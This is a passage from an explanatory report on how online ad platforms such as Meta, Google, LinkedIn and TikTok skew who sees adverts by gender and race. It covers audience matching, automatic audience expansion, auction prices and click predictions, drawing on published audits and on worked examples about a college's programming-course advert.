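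This estimate assumes that VRS works as intended, but a second measurement supports it. Imana and colleagues uploaded each group separately and checked how many accounts Meta had matched. Black people made up 43% of the matched accounts and white people 57%. The gender balance had also shifted, with men making up 45% of matched accounts, the same as their share of impressions with VRS switched on.

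A 43:57 split means Meta matched white people about a third more often than Black people. If it found accounts for 60% of the white people, for example, it found accounts for about 45% of the Black people. An advertiser who knew these rates could compensate by uploading 17,100 Black people and 12,900 white people, which would match about 7,700 in each group. Meta reports audience sizes only as ranges, so the correction would be approximate.

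These lists were for direct targeting, but matching can unbalance a source audience in the same way. The college might believe that the model is learning from equal numbers of two groups when the matched audience is 43% one group and 57% the other.

The college has even less control if it lets Meta assemble the source audience. Meta can build a lookalike audience from people who responded to an advertiser's earlier adverts, using up to 180 days of data and updating its prediction model as more people respond. If 56% of the people who saw the college's last advert were men, and women and men clicked at the same rate, 56% of the new source audience would be men. The new lookalike model would then learn from a skew that arose when Meta delivered the previous advert.

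### Automatic expansion in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods depend on the platform showing the advert only to people in the selected audience. By 2026, platforms often no longer did this. They increasingly treated a lookalike audience as a suggestion and looked for other people who might respond.

According to Meta's guide *Advantage lookalike*, updated in June 2026, this expansion is on by default for campaigns with supported objectives, but developers can switch it off. However, Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, from the same month, describes expansion as enforced for many goals, including clicks, landing page views and conversions on an advertiser's website.

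Jon Loomer Digital's trade guide *Lookalike Audiences Automatically Expand for More Performance Goals* suggests how these rules might fit together. It reports that advertisers can still restrict delivery to a lookalike audience if their campaign's objective is awareness, traffic or engagement, but cannot prevent expansion if the objective is sales, leads or app promotion and they want results such as link clicks or conversions. If this is right, the college could keep its lookalike audience as a firm limit when it seeks website visits, but not when it seeks enrolments under a sales or leads objective.

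When Meta expands a lookalike audience, it stays within the advertiser's choices of location, age and gender, and does not show the advert to people the advertiser has excluded. So if the college had advertised only to women, expansion would not add men.

Meta's broader option, *Advantage+ audience*, has fewer limits. Meta names location, minimum age, language and exclusion lists as constraints that the system will respect, but does not name gender. Meta turns the option on if an advertiser leaves age, gender, interests and uploaded lists at their default settings and does not explicitly opt out.

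Expansion also affects advertisers who try to avoid lookalike models. According to Meta's *Advantage custom audience*, Meta expands uploaded lists by default for supported objectives, but advertisers can opt out. If the college used its own model to choose 10,000 women and 10,000 men, Meta could still show the advert to people not on the list. Auditors who use uploaded lists to infer race from location would need to switch expansion off for the same reason.

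Google has made a similar change to Demand Gen, its campaign type for YouTube and other Google services. Lookalike audiences there came in three sizes, covering about 2.5%, 5% or 10% of users in the chosen location, and an advert could not be shown to anyone outside the chosen audience. Google's *Use Lookalike segments in Demand Gen campaigns as a Targeting Constraint* explains that the default is moving to a "suggestion mode", but that advertisers can opt out and keep the old limit. The change took effect in March 2026, according to the trade report *Google quietly strips lookalikes hard targeting control in Demand Gen*, from PPC Land. In Video brand campaigns, the chosen size still limits who can see an advert, according to PPC Land's *Google Video campaigns gain the lookalike reach controls Demand Gen lost*.

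In suggestion mode, the lookalike audience influences who sees the advert but no longer determines who is eligible to see it. WeChat similarly used its lookalike scores in 2019 as a weight when predicting who would click.

Suppose the college has a lookalike audience that is exactly half women, and its advert reaches 10,000 people. Of these, 6,000 are in the lookalike audience, evenly split between women and men. The other 4,000 are people the platform added, and 70% of them are men. The advert therefore reaches 5,800 men and 4,200 women, even though both the lookalike audience and the delivery within it were balanced.

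The college might not be able to see where the imbalance came from. PPC Land notes that Google still reports results from an expanded lookalike audience in the same row as before, with a "signal" tag for the new mode. If the share of men rose after March 2026, the college could mistakenly attribute the increase to its source audience when the extra men had come from outside the lookalike audience.

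## How competition for users skews a balanced audience

Suppose the college switches off audience expansion, its eligible audience has equal numbers of women and men, and Meta predicts the same click rate for all of them. The course advert then has the same total value in every auction, but it can still reach mostly men if other advertisers compete more strongly for women.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, give a simple example of two advertisers with similar bids and budgets. One sells something like clothing and targets only women, while the other advertises a job and targets everyone. The clothing advert takes some of the places where women would have seen the job advert, but none where men would have seen it. Researchers call this a competitive spillover, because one advertiser's choices change who sees another's advert.

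### How the skew changes with the budget

The figures below are invented. The women in the eligible audience create 100,000 openings for an advert in total, and so do the men. Other advertisers bid more for women, so more of the women's openings are expensive. The price of an opening is what the college must pay to outbid its highest-bidding rival.

| Price per impression | Women's openings | Men's openings |
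|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 cents | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 cents | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 cents | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Software that looks for the cheapest impressions buys the one-cent openings first, then the two-cent ones, and so on until the money runs out:

| Budget | Impressions, women | Impressions, men | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars | 10,000 | 30,000 | 75% |
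| 1,400 dollars | 30,000 | 60,000 | 67% |
| 2,900 dollars | 60,000 | 80,000 | 57% |
| 5,300 dollars | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

The skew shrinks as the budget rises, and disappears only when the college buys every opening. The college could not identify the cause from its bill. With a budget of 400 dollars, it pays one cent per impression for both women and men. The average opening costs 3 cents for women and 2.3 cents for men, but the college pays nothing for the auctions it loses, so their prices don't appear on its bill.

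A bid wins every auction with a lower price and loses every auction with a higher one, so an advertiser can rule out expensive impressions but not cheap ones. *Bidding for Representative Allocations for Display Advertising* (Ghosh, McAfee and colleagues, 2009) proves that even random bids cannot be expected to win a larger share of expensive impressions than of cheap ones. They can win equal shares, though. If the college entered a random tenth of the auctions and bid more than 4 cents each time, it would win about 10,000 impressions in each group for 530 dollars. A small budget therefore skews this campaign only because the software spends it on the cheapest impressions.

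Price can cause a skew even if click probabilities vary in the same way among women and men. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with 1,000 women and 1,000 men whose click probabilities came from the same distribution. The platform showed an advert if the payment per click, multiplied by the click probability, exceeded the value of showing something else. A click paid 0.2 and the alternative was worth 0.03 for a man, so a man saw the advert if his click probability was above 15%. If the alternative were worth 0.1 for a woman, she would see the advert only if her click probability was above 50%. About 9% of men and 3% of women would pass these thresholds under the simulated distribution. The women who saw the advert would also click more often than the men who saw it.

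### A careers advert in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a skew of this kind in a field test on Facebook. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), whose advert had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". They ran the advert as a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, open to women and men over 18.

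The website bid at most 20 cents per click. At the end of each day, it paused any campaign that had passed 5,000 viewers. If a campaign had reached fewer than 5,000 people after a week, the website raised its bid, to no more than 60 cents. It did this in 29 countries, most of them relatively wealthy.

Men received 2,531,798 impressions (56%) and women 1,983,915. The table breaks this down by age. Its last column shows how much more Facebook suggested bidding for women than for men of the same age, as estimated from separate data that Lambrecht and Tucker collected.

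| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Men's share | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 53% | 1 cent |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 57% | 12 cents |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 59% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 58% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 401,925 | 329,924 | 55% | 8 cents |

Women clicked at a higher rate than men in every age group, with an average of 0.167% compared with 0.131% for men. This offset the fact that women saw the ad less often, so the totals were almost equal, with 3,570 clicks from men and 3,507 from women. Someone who measured balance by clicks would therefore have missed the imbalance in who saw the ad.

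### Was price the cause?

Lambrecht and Tucker first considered whether Facebook had correctly predicted that women were less interested. They rejected this explanation because women clicked more often than men. But Facebook chose which women saw the advert, so their click rate may not represent women in general. Higher prices for showing adverts to women would raise the click rate among those who saw it, as in the simulation by Baumann and colleagues. Facebook could also have raised it by underestimating women's interest.

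The researchers next checked whether women were harder to reach on Facebook. In the United States, women made up 54% of users and were more active than men. An American campaign aimed at people interested in science or engineering could have reached 33 million women and 26 million men. The worldwide figures are less clear. Women made up 59% of active users, but men held 56% of profiles, the same as their share of the advert's impressions. Neither worldwide figure is an ideal baseline, because the website paused its 191 campaigns at similar sizes, so small countries counted for almost as much as large ones.

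Lambrecht and Tucker also tested whether Facebook had learned local prejudices about women's careers, using World Bank data on women's employment, education and legal equality. The gap in reach was not significantly different in countries that scored above the median on these measures. The gap in impressions differed significantly on two of the measures. It was larger where more women worked, but smaller where more girls had a secondary education.

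The remaining explanation was that ads cost more to show to women. The average prices the website paid per click, 12.086 cents for men and 12.087 cents for women, do not rule this out, because the website had set the same maximum bid for everyone and the averages exclude the auctions it lost. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore looked at the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers in each country. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. The difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44, where the skew was also large. The match is rough, however, since men received 58% of impressions among people aged 45 to 54, where the suggested bids differed by only about 3 cents.

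Advertisers may have good commercial reasons to pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker examined data from an online retailer of goods such as picture frames and coat racks. Among people who clicked on its adverts, women were more likely than men to add something to their shopping carts, so a woman's click was worth more to the retailer. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said that the same problem would affect adverts for housing, insurance and banking jobs.

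Lambrecht and Tucker also ran smaller tests in the United States on three other platforms, where the careers advert again reached more men. The costs below are calculated from the click rates and spending they reported. The Google figures exclude people of unknown gender.

| Platform | Men's share of impressions | Cost per 1,000 impressions, women | Cost per 1,000 impressions, men |
|---|---|---|---|
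| Google's display network | 59% | 3.42 dollars | 1.84 dollars |
| Instagram | 86% | 4.70 dollars | 5.61 dollars |
| Twitter | 56% | 0.59 dollars | 0.71 dollars |

Google was the only platform where impressions cost more for women than for men. On Instagram, women clicked less than half as often as men, so predicted engagement may explain much of the skew there. The impression costs exclude lost auctions, so women may still have been more expensive to reach on Instagram and Twitter. The tests show that the skew was not unique to Facebook, but its cause may have differed between platforms.

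In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in 101 campaigns, each aimed at one high school. Girls received 24 fewer impressions than boys on average, although girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on other advertisers' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not observe Facebook's algorithm. Price is still the explanation that best fits their Facebook results, but a more direct test would have to vary how much the advertiser spent.

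### Identical adverts with different budgets

Ali and colleagues ran that experiment. They gave copies of one advert daily budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 dollars, with several copies at each level. They ran the set twice, first targeting all adult users in the United States and then targeting their lists of random phone numbers.

The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. The correlation (where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 for all US users and −0.73 for the phone-number lists. Ali and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been stronger for all US users because Facebook had more people to choose from.

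The advert and its target audience stayed the same, so neither can explain the change on its own. However, Ali and colleagues usually asked Facebook to optimise for clicks, so a larger budget could change who saw the advert through predicted click rates as well as prices. The experiment therefore shows that the budget affects the gender balance. The higher price of reaching women is a likely reason, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of price as completely as the simulation does.

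The two studies' results can be reconciled. Lambrecht and Tucker's advert reached mostly men, supposedly because women cost more to reach, while Ali and colleagues reached mostly women at high budgets. But Lambrecht and Tucker usually bid no more than 20 cents per click, when Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents, and raised that limit only where it had bought too few viewers. Their result therefore resembles the low-budget end of the later experiment. A maximum bid and a budget are different settings, but raising either can let a campaign buy more expensive impressions.

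Price can also explain why men's share fell below half. In the college example, their share stops falling at 50% because women and men create equal numbers of openings. If women used Facebook more and created 150,000 openings at the same mix of prices, men's share would start at 67%. It would fall to 47% once the college bought the three-cent openings, and to 40% if it bought every opening.

An advertiser therefore cannot rely on a bigger budget to produce an even split, because the audience may still skew towards men or may end up skewing towards women. Higher bids do not guarantee an even split either. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, tested adverts on Meta at two bid levels. At the high bid, only 34.5% of the impressions for their generic advert went to women. The low-bid adverts received only about 1,600 impressions in total, too few to show what difference the bid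 made.

Women also cost more to reach in the Google campaign that Corpus and Koenecke studied, but other groups can cost more elsewhere. *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues, 2023) notes that advertisers on American television pay more for younger and more male audiences. It attributes this partly to how much people watch, because advertisers have fewer chances to reach someone who rarely watches television. Online, older people are harder to find, according to one of the paper's authors, quoted by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Older people could therefore cost more to reach online, and a cheap campaign could miss them.

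### Is it discrimination if no one considered gender?

One objection is that a price effect cannot be discrimination, because no one considered gender. A skewed audience indeed does not prove that anyone intended to exclude women. The careers website wanted to reach both women and men and bid the same for each. Software that only minimises cost would treat a woman and a man alike if they were equally expensive to reach and equally likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing such an algorithm would not have exposed any bias, since its stated aim would be to save advertisers money.

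But other advertisers may well have considered gender. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (Nasr, 2019) gives the example of companies that aim makeup adverts at women. Each company's targeting may look reasonable, but together the companies can raise the price of reaching women and cause what Nasr calls "emergent discrimination" in who sees a job advert. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to counter this by running their careers advert separately for each gender, but Facebook rejected the attempt because it did not let employment advertisers exclude women or men. Retailers could therefore make women more expensive to reach by using gender in their targeting, while the careers website could not use gender to compensate.

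The main reply to the objection is that a woman who misses the advert for a programming course she would have taken loses just as much whether the college excluded her or a makeup company outbid it. This is true, but a man who misses the advert loses just as much too, so the complaint is stronger when it concerns unequal chances. With a budget of 1,400 dollars, the college's advert fills 60% of the men's openings and only 30% of the women's. That gap is the same size whether or not anyone intended it, and it matters more for a course or a job than for running shoes.

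Competition is unlikely to close the gap by itself. The economist Gary Becker argued that market forces could limit discrimination in hiring, because an employer who hires people others reject can pay them less. Lambrecht and Tucker note that advertising reverses this incentive, because women cost more to reach. An advertiser trying to save money will therefore tend to show its adverts to fewer women.

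The objection is stronger as a point about cost. If the college spent the 530 dollars from the random-bidding example on the cheapest impressions, it would get 33,900 for men and 12,600 for women instead of 10,000 for each. The campaign would be far more skewed towards men, but it would also show the advert to women more often.

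## How predicted engagement decides who sees an advert

An advert's audience can skew towards women or men if one group costs more to reach or if the platform expects one group to click more often, and either difference is enough by itself.

Predictions can do this from the first impression. When the college launches the advert for its programming course, Meta has no clicks on it to learn from. The first auction still needs an estimated action rate, so the model has to base this estimate on how people responded to other adverts.

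### Predicting clicks on a new advert

Suppose the college illustrates its advert with a screen of computer code. Software can recognise what the picture shows and process the text. The platform also has records of earlier adverts with similar content, including who saw them and who clicked. The invented click rates below compare people whose online behaviour resembles Robin's with people whose behaviour resembles Sam's.

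| Picture in earlier adverts | People like Robin | People like Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 3% | 1% |
| Students talking | 1.5% | 2.5% |

From these rates, the model predicts that Robin is three times as likely as Sam to click on the new advert. In the earlier example, the course advert beat a running-shoe advert whenever its estimated action rate was above 2%, so only Robin would see it. If the college had used a picture of students talking, only Sam would have seen it.

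A real model learns how much weight to give many features of adverts and people, and combinations of them, rather than looking up rates in a table. Gender does not have to be one of these features. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of women and men, 60% of the men and 30% of the women behave like Robin, and everyone else behaves like Sam. The code picture would then be shown to an audience that is 67% men, and the other picture to one that is 36% men.

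The auction can also turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in delivery. If the model predicted a rate of 2.1% for every man and 1.9% for every woman, only men would see the course advert.

The advertiser's identity can matter as well as the picture. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) point out in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* that platforms consider the past behaviour of "similar" users as well as that of the person in question. A Black person might therefore get a higher score for a for-profit college's advert because other Black people had interacted with that college, or because similar colleges had targeted them in the past.

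### How showings become data

A platform finds out whether a person would click on an advert only if it shows them the advert. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes this as a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions determine what data it later learns from. A lender has the same problem, because it finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them.

This can preserve a mistake. Suppose women and men would both click on the course advert 2.5% of the time. The platform first shows it to 100 women and 100 men, and by chance three men and one woman click. If the model relied only on these results, and the advert still needed a rate above 2% to win, the next 1,000 impressions would all go to men:

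| | Men: clicks / impressions | Men: estimated rate | Women: clicks / impressions | Women: estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 200 impressions | 3 / 100 | 3% | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| After 1,000 more | 28 / 1,100 | 2.5% | 1 / 100 | 1% |

The estimate for men becomes accurate, but the estimate for women never improves. This mistake can easily arise by chance, since 100 women would produce one click or none about 28% of the time. The platform could correct it by sometimes showing the advert to people it predicts are less likely to click, but it would lose some clicks whenever those predictions were right.

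The loop can also continue from one campaign to the next. If Sam never sees adverts for technical courses, Sam's history will contain no clicks on them, and a later model will have little basis for predicting an interest. Baumann notes that recommendations can also change people's interests, and that feedback loops can reduce a bias as well as preserve or reinforce it.

In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested how behaviour affects advertising on TikTok. In March and April 2026, they ran automated accounts that watched videos and reacted to a random 10% of them. Adverts made up 25.7% of what accounts saw when they only scrolled, 30.8% when they liked videos and 35.2% when they shared them. The researchers chose how each account behaved, so this is good evidence that behaviour affects how many adverts people see.

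The share of adverts also rose as accounts watched more videos. A feedback loop could explain this, because an account that saw more adverts would react to more of them and might then receive still more. But Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that TikTok might instead show new users fewer adverts.

### Bodybuilding and cosmetics

Ali and colleagues tested how an advert's content affects who sees it on Facebook by running one advert about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics. Both ran at the same time with the same budget, and neither targeted women or men. On average, the bodybuilding advert's audience was over 75% men (the paper's introduction gives over 80%), while the cosmetics advert's was over 90% women.

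To find out which part of the adverts affected who saw them, the researchers replaced the pictures with blank squares and removed all the text. Only the links remained, one to a bodybuilding website and the other to the website of the magazine *Elle*. The audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding advert and 40% for the *Elle* advert, so the link alone may have had a small effect. Adding a headline or text changed these shares little, but adding the pictures changed them to 91% and 5%.

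The researchers then swapped the pictures, pairing the bodybuilding text with a picture of cosmetics and vice versa. Both skews shrank, and the cosmetics text with the bodybuilding picture came closest to an even split.

These skews were there from the beginning, which suggests that they did not come from the feedback loop, for example through men clicking more often on the first few showings of the bodybuilding advert. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures after the adverts had been running for about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender proportions had reversed, although women's and men's click rates had not changed significantly. Facebook seemed to be responding to the new picture rather than to people's reactions.

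### Pictures that people could not see

A further experiment more completely separated the effect of the picture from the effect of people's reactions to it. Ali and colleagues chose five pictures they expected to interest mostly men and five they expected to interest mostly women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies looked like white squares on Facebook, but the files still contained the data of the original pictures.

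The researchers ran the ten originals, the ten transparent copies and five truly blank pictures at the same time, with the same text and link. They chose reach rather than clicks as the advertising objective because Facebook adjusted the contrast under the clicks objective, which made the hidden pictures visible.

| Audience | Men reached by "masculine" pictures | Men reached by "feminine" pictures |
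|---|---|---|
| Lists of random phone numbers | 43% | 39% |
| All adult Facebook users in the United States | 58% | 44% |

The transparent copies reached about the same proportions of women and men as the originals. Among all US users, the difference between the "masculine" and "feminine" transparent copies had a Z-score of over 10, which would be very unlikely by chance alone.

Early clicks cannot explain this result, because everyone who saw a transparent copy saw a white square. Facebook must have sorted the adverts by the data in the image files, though the researchers could not tell how. It might have ignored the transparency, or its software might have recognised detail that remained in the nearly white version.

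### Eleven kinds of job

Ali and colleagues next advertised eleven kinds of job, with links to real listings. Each job had five versions of its advert, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All of them ran for 24 hours with the same audience and bidding strategy. These are some of the results, with the five versions combined:

| Job | Gender of people reached | Race of people reached |
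|---|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men | 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women | |
| Janitor | Over 65% women | Over 75% Black |
| Taxi driver | | 75% Black |

The researchers compared every pair of jobs, using a stricter significance threshold because there were 55 comparisons. Most of the differences in gender and race remained significant.

The gender figures are more reliable than the racial ones, because the researchers inferred race from location. For the job adverts, they targeted Black voters around Charlotte and white voters around Raleigh, and did not repeat the test with the areas reversed. If taxi work was more popular around Charlotte, the taxi advert would have appeared to favour Black people.

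Suppose the college advertises its programming and bookkeeping courses to the same 1,000 women and 1,000 men at the same time. If other advertisers bid more for women, that affects both adverts, so competition alone may not explain the differences between jobs.

| Predictions | Advert | Women reached | Men reached | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both adverts | Programming | 200 | 300 | 60% |
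| Same for both adverts | Bookkeeping | 200 | 300 | 60% |
| Different for each advert | Programming | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Different for each advert | Bookkeeping | 300 | 200 | 40% |

In the first two rows, competition skews the audiences of both adverts equally towards men. The gap of 40 percentage points between the audiences appears only when the platform makes different predictions for the two adverts.

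Competition could still affect the size of a gap. An advert with higher predicted click rates among everyone would win more of the expensive auctions for women, as would an advert with a larger budget. But raising the budget from 1 to 50 dollars a day lowered men's share of the audience only from over 55% to under 45%. The job adverts' audiences ranged from 90% to 15% men, so price is unlikely to account for most of that difference.

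### Housing adverts

In the housing adverts, Ali and colleagues varied whether a home was for sale or for rent and whether it seemed cheap or luxurious. They also ran a generic advert that linked to Google. Every advert ran for 12 hours to two audiences, this time with the areas reversed in the second.

An estimated 49% of the people who saw the advert for cheap homes to buy were white, compared with 27% for luxury rentals. The luxury rentals had an audience similar to the generic advert's, so the gap arose because the advert for cheap homes reached a larger share of white people, not because Facebook steered the luxury rentals towards Black people. The researchers could not say which feature of the advert for cheap homes caused this. They found little gender skew in any of the housing adverts.

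### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Lumber work and supermarket work require different skills, so these job adverts do not rule out the defence that Facebook was finding the best-qualified people.

The 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues, which paired similar jobs to address this defence, covered three kinds of work:

| Job | More men | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
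| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 18% of sales jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers) |

Suppose 80% of the men and 60% of the women in an evenly split audience can drive. If a platform showed driving jobs only to qualified people, men would make up about 57% of those who saw the Domino's advert and about 57% of those who saw the Instacart advert, because the same people are qualified for both jobs. A difference in qualifications can therefore explain why both adverts reach more men than women, but not why one reaches a higher proportion of men than the other.

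The researchers ran the adverts in February 2021 with gender-neutral pictures and text. They gave each advert a budget of 50 dollars and aimed for actions such as job applications. They tested each pair of adverts with three audiences on Facebook and three on LinkedIn.

On Facebook, the two adverts reached significantly different audiences in all nine trials. For example, the Domino's advert reached relatively more men than the Instacart one, and Netflix's reached relatively more women than Nvidia's. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine trials showed a significant difference, and it was barely significant. Nine independent tests at this significance threshold would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of skew.

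However, the LinkedIn tests could have missed a moderate skew. The table gives the impressions from one of the three audiences:

| Employer | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54% |
| Nvidia | 232 | 258 | 53% |
| Netflix | 240 | 272 | 53% |
| Leith Automotive | 145 | 160 | 52% |
| Reeds Jewelers | 192 | 166 | 46% |

The Domino's and Instacart adverts had so few impressions that the test could detect only a difference of about 6.5 percentage points or more, and they differed by 5.3. The figures also omit between 31% and 44% of impressions, because LinkedIn hid the location when an area had only one or two recipients. The audit therefore shows that Facebook had a skew that qualifications could not explain, but it does not rule out such a skew on LinkedIn.

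Imana and colleagues then repeated the Facebook tests with the reach objective to check whether asking for applications had caused the skew. The gaps became smaller, but at least two of the three trials for each kind of job still showed a significant difference. Asking for applications may therefore have increased the skew without being its only cause. Predictions about individuals could still have contributed under the reach objective, because Facebook's auction at the time also depended on how interesting each person was likely to find an advert.

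### For-profit and public colleges

The 2024 education audit applied the same idea to race. Black students made up 25% of students at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14% at public ones. Imana and colleagues paired colleges that offered part-time online degrees and were not very selective:

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
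| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

Five of the six colleges admitted at least 73% of applicants, and the sixth, Monroe, admitted 49%. Differences in academic qualifications should therefore matter less than for selective colleges.

The researchers ran the adverts on Meta's platforms between April 2023 and April 2024. They showed each pair for 24 hours to lists of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters, with 50 dollars per advert. In the first round, the headlines differed only in the college's name, and each advert had a picture of its college's campus or logo. The researchers tested each pair twice, swapping the areas from which they drew Black and white voters.

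The for-profit college's advert reached a larger share of Black people in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The exception was one of the two tests of American InterContinental and Fort Hays, the pair with the smallest difference in Black enrolment.

In the second round, the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own adverts. They chose Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones, because each type of college had shown those faces more often. The skew increased, and in one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, the gap in the Black share of the audience was 7 percentage points with neutral pictures and 11 with realistic ones. The advertiser's choice of picture therefore seems to have added to an existing skew.

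A third round featured DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, universities whose marketing or recruitment had faced legal scrutiny. The researchers paired them with the same three public universities and found a significant skew in two of the three pairs. An estimated 52% of the people who saw DeVry's advert were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

A for-profit college could target Black and white people equally and still have its advert reach relatively more Black people. This extra exposure is not necessarily an advantage. The researchers cite evidence that students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere.

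Matching admission standards does not guarantee that people are equally interested in both colleges, a weakness the audit shares with the job tests. For instance, Black people might have been more familiar with Strayer. The researchers reduced this risk by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to people in a state unconnected with the colleges' locations, but they could not eliminate it.

### Is the skew just relevance?

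A platform could therefore offer another defence, that it shows people what interests them. This has merit, because people have limited patience for adverts and advertisers do not want to pay for showings that nobody cares about. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, 80% of the people who saw the country music list were white, compared with 13% for hip-hop and 45% for a general list. The researchers accept that these differences could arise because the platform was showing people relevant adverts, as intended.

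If groups really do differ in interest, even perfect predictions will produce a skew, and removing it will cost clicks. Suppose 1.5% of men and 1% of women would click on the programming advert:

| How the platform divides 10,000 impressions | Clicks from men | Clicks from women | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 8,000 men, 2,000 women | 120 | 20 | 140 |

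The uneven split gives the college 15 more clicks for the same number of impressions. In a simulation in Baumann's dissertation, showing adverts to equal shares of each group often cost platforms much more than giving interested people in each group an equal chance of seeing them.

The defence is weak because 30 women in the table who would have clicked no longer see the advert, even though the platform gains clicks overall. Even if the difference between groups is real, these women were interested, and they lose the opportunity because people with similar histories tend to click less often.

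The experiments also do not show that Facebook's predictions reflected real interest. The clearest evidence against this is that Facebook delivered the adverts with transparent pictures as if an invisible picture could appeal more to men than to women. That case was artificial, and Facebook's predictions may have been better for pictures people could see. The early skew in the other adverts shows that Facebook made its predictions before people responded, but it does not show that the predictions were wrong.

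Click rates from an ordinary campaign cannot establish whether women and men differ in their interest in an advert, because the platform has already chosen who sees it. A better test would be to show each advert to a random sample of its eligible audience and compare the click rates of women and men. Earlier advertising may still have shaped the interests this test measures.

The defence is also weaker for jobs and education than for music, because someone who misses a job advert may never know that the job existed, while another hip-hop list is easy to find. Ali and colleagues contrast Facebook with print and television, where people can pick up a magazine or watch a programme meant for others. A Facebook user cannot see or correct a prediction that they are uninterested in lumber work.

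### Newer systems and AI-generated adverts

Ali and colleagues published their experiments in 2019, and the comparison of Facebook and LinkedIn dates from 2021. Meta has since changed its prediction models and introduced VRS for housing, job and credit adverts. None of the newer studies in this section repeats the transparent-picture test, the eleven-job experiment or the LinkedIn audit on the systems in use in 2026, so the size of those skews today is uncertain.

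The 2019 and 2021 figures may be especially out of date for adverts under VRS. But VRS did not cover the education adverts of 2023 and 2024, which provide the most recent evidence here from paired tests on Meta without VRS.

Corpus and Koenecke found that a 2024 Google Search campaign for a state website that helps people start businesses skewed towards men. Because they evaluated a real campaign instead of comparing a pair of adverts, they could not separate the effect of Google's predictions from the effects of price or of who was searching.

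On TikTok, Sabri and colleagues found no significant difference between the categories of adverts shown to accounts with typically male names, such as Jacob, and typically female ones, such as Emily. But TikTok may not infer gender from names, and the accounts reacted to videos at random, so TikTok could not infer it from their behaviour either. Real women and men may behave differently, and a model could use those differences. The study also measured what each account saw, which does not show who would receive a particular job advert.

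AI-generated pictures may be another source of skew. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) examines the gender and race of people in real adverts and in pictures from the image generators DALL-E 3, Flux and AuraFlow. It doesn't examine who sees the pictures, but the people shown could affect that. Pictures had the largest effect in the 2019 experiments, and realistic pictures with faces increased the skew in the education audit. If the college asked for a picture of a programmer and the generator usually drew a man, the advert could reach a more male audience even though the college never decided to show a man.

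## Why balance at one stage does not carry to the next

Suppose the college has an eligible audience of 10,000 women and 10,000 men. Because of prices, predictions or both, its advert reaches 6% of the women (600) and 10% of the men (1,000). Women are half of the eligible audience but only 37.5% of the people reached.

The general formula uses two quantities for each group g. One is e(g), the group's share of the eligible audience. The other is w(g), its delivery rate, which is the proportion of its eligible members who see the advert. The group's share of the people reached is then:

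share(g) = e(g) × w(g) ÷ [sum of e(h) × w(h) over every group h]

For women, this is 0.5 × 0.06 ÷ (0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.10), or 0.03 ÷ 0.08.

If e(g) is the same for every group, it cancels, and the groups get equal shares only if their delivery rates, w(g), are also equal. Balancing a lookalike model can equalise e(g), but delivery determines w(g).

With two groups, it is easier to count the number of women per man:

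women per man reached = women per man eligible × (women's rate ÷ men's rate)

In the example, 1 × 0.6 gives 0.6 women per man. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so rates of 0.6% and 1% would produce the same skew. An unbalanced eligible audience can produce a balanced result if the difference in rates offsets the imbalance. Balancing the eligible audience is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for balancing reach.

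### Compensating with an uneven audience

The college could try to use the formula in reverse. If men see the advert at 10/6 times the rate of women, the college needs 10/6 times as many eligible women as men, so 62.5% of the audience must be women. With 12,500 women and 7,500 men, the advert would reach 750 of each.

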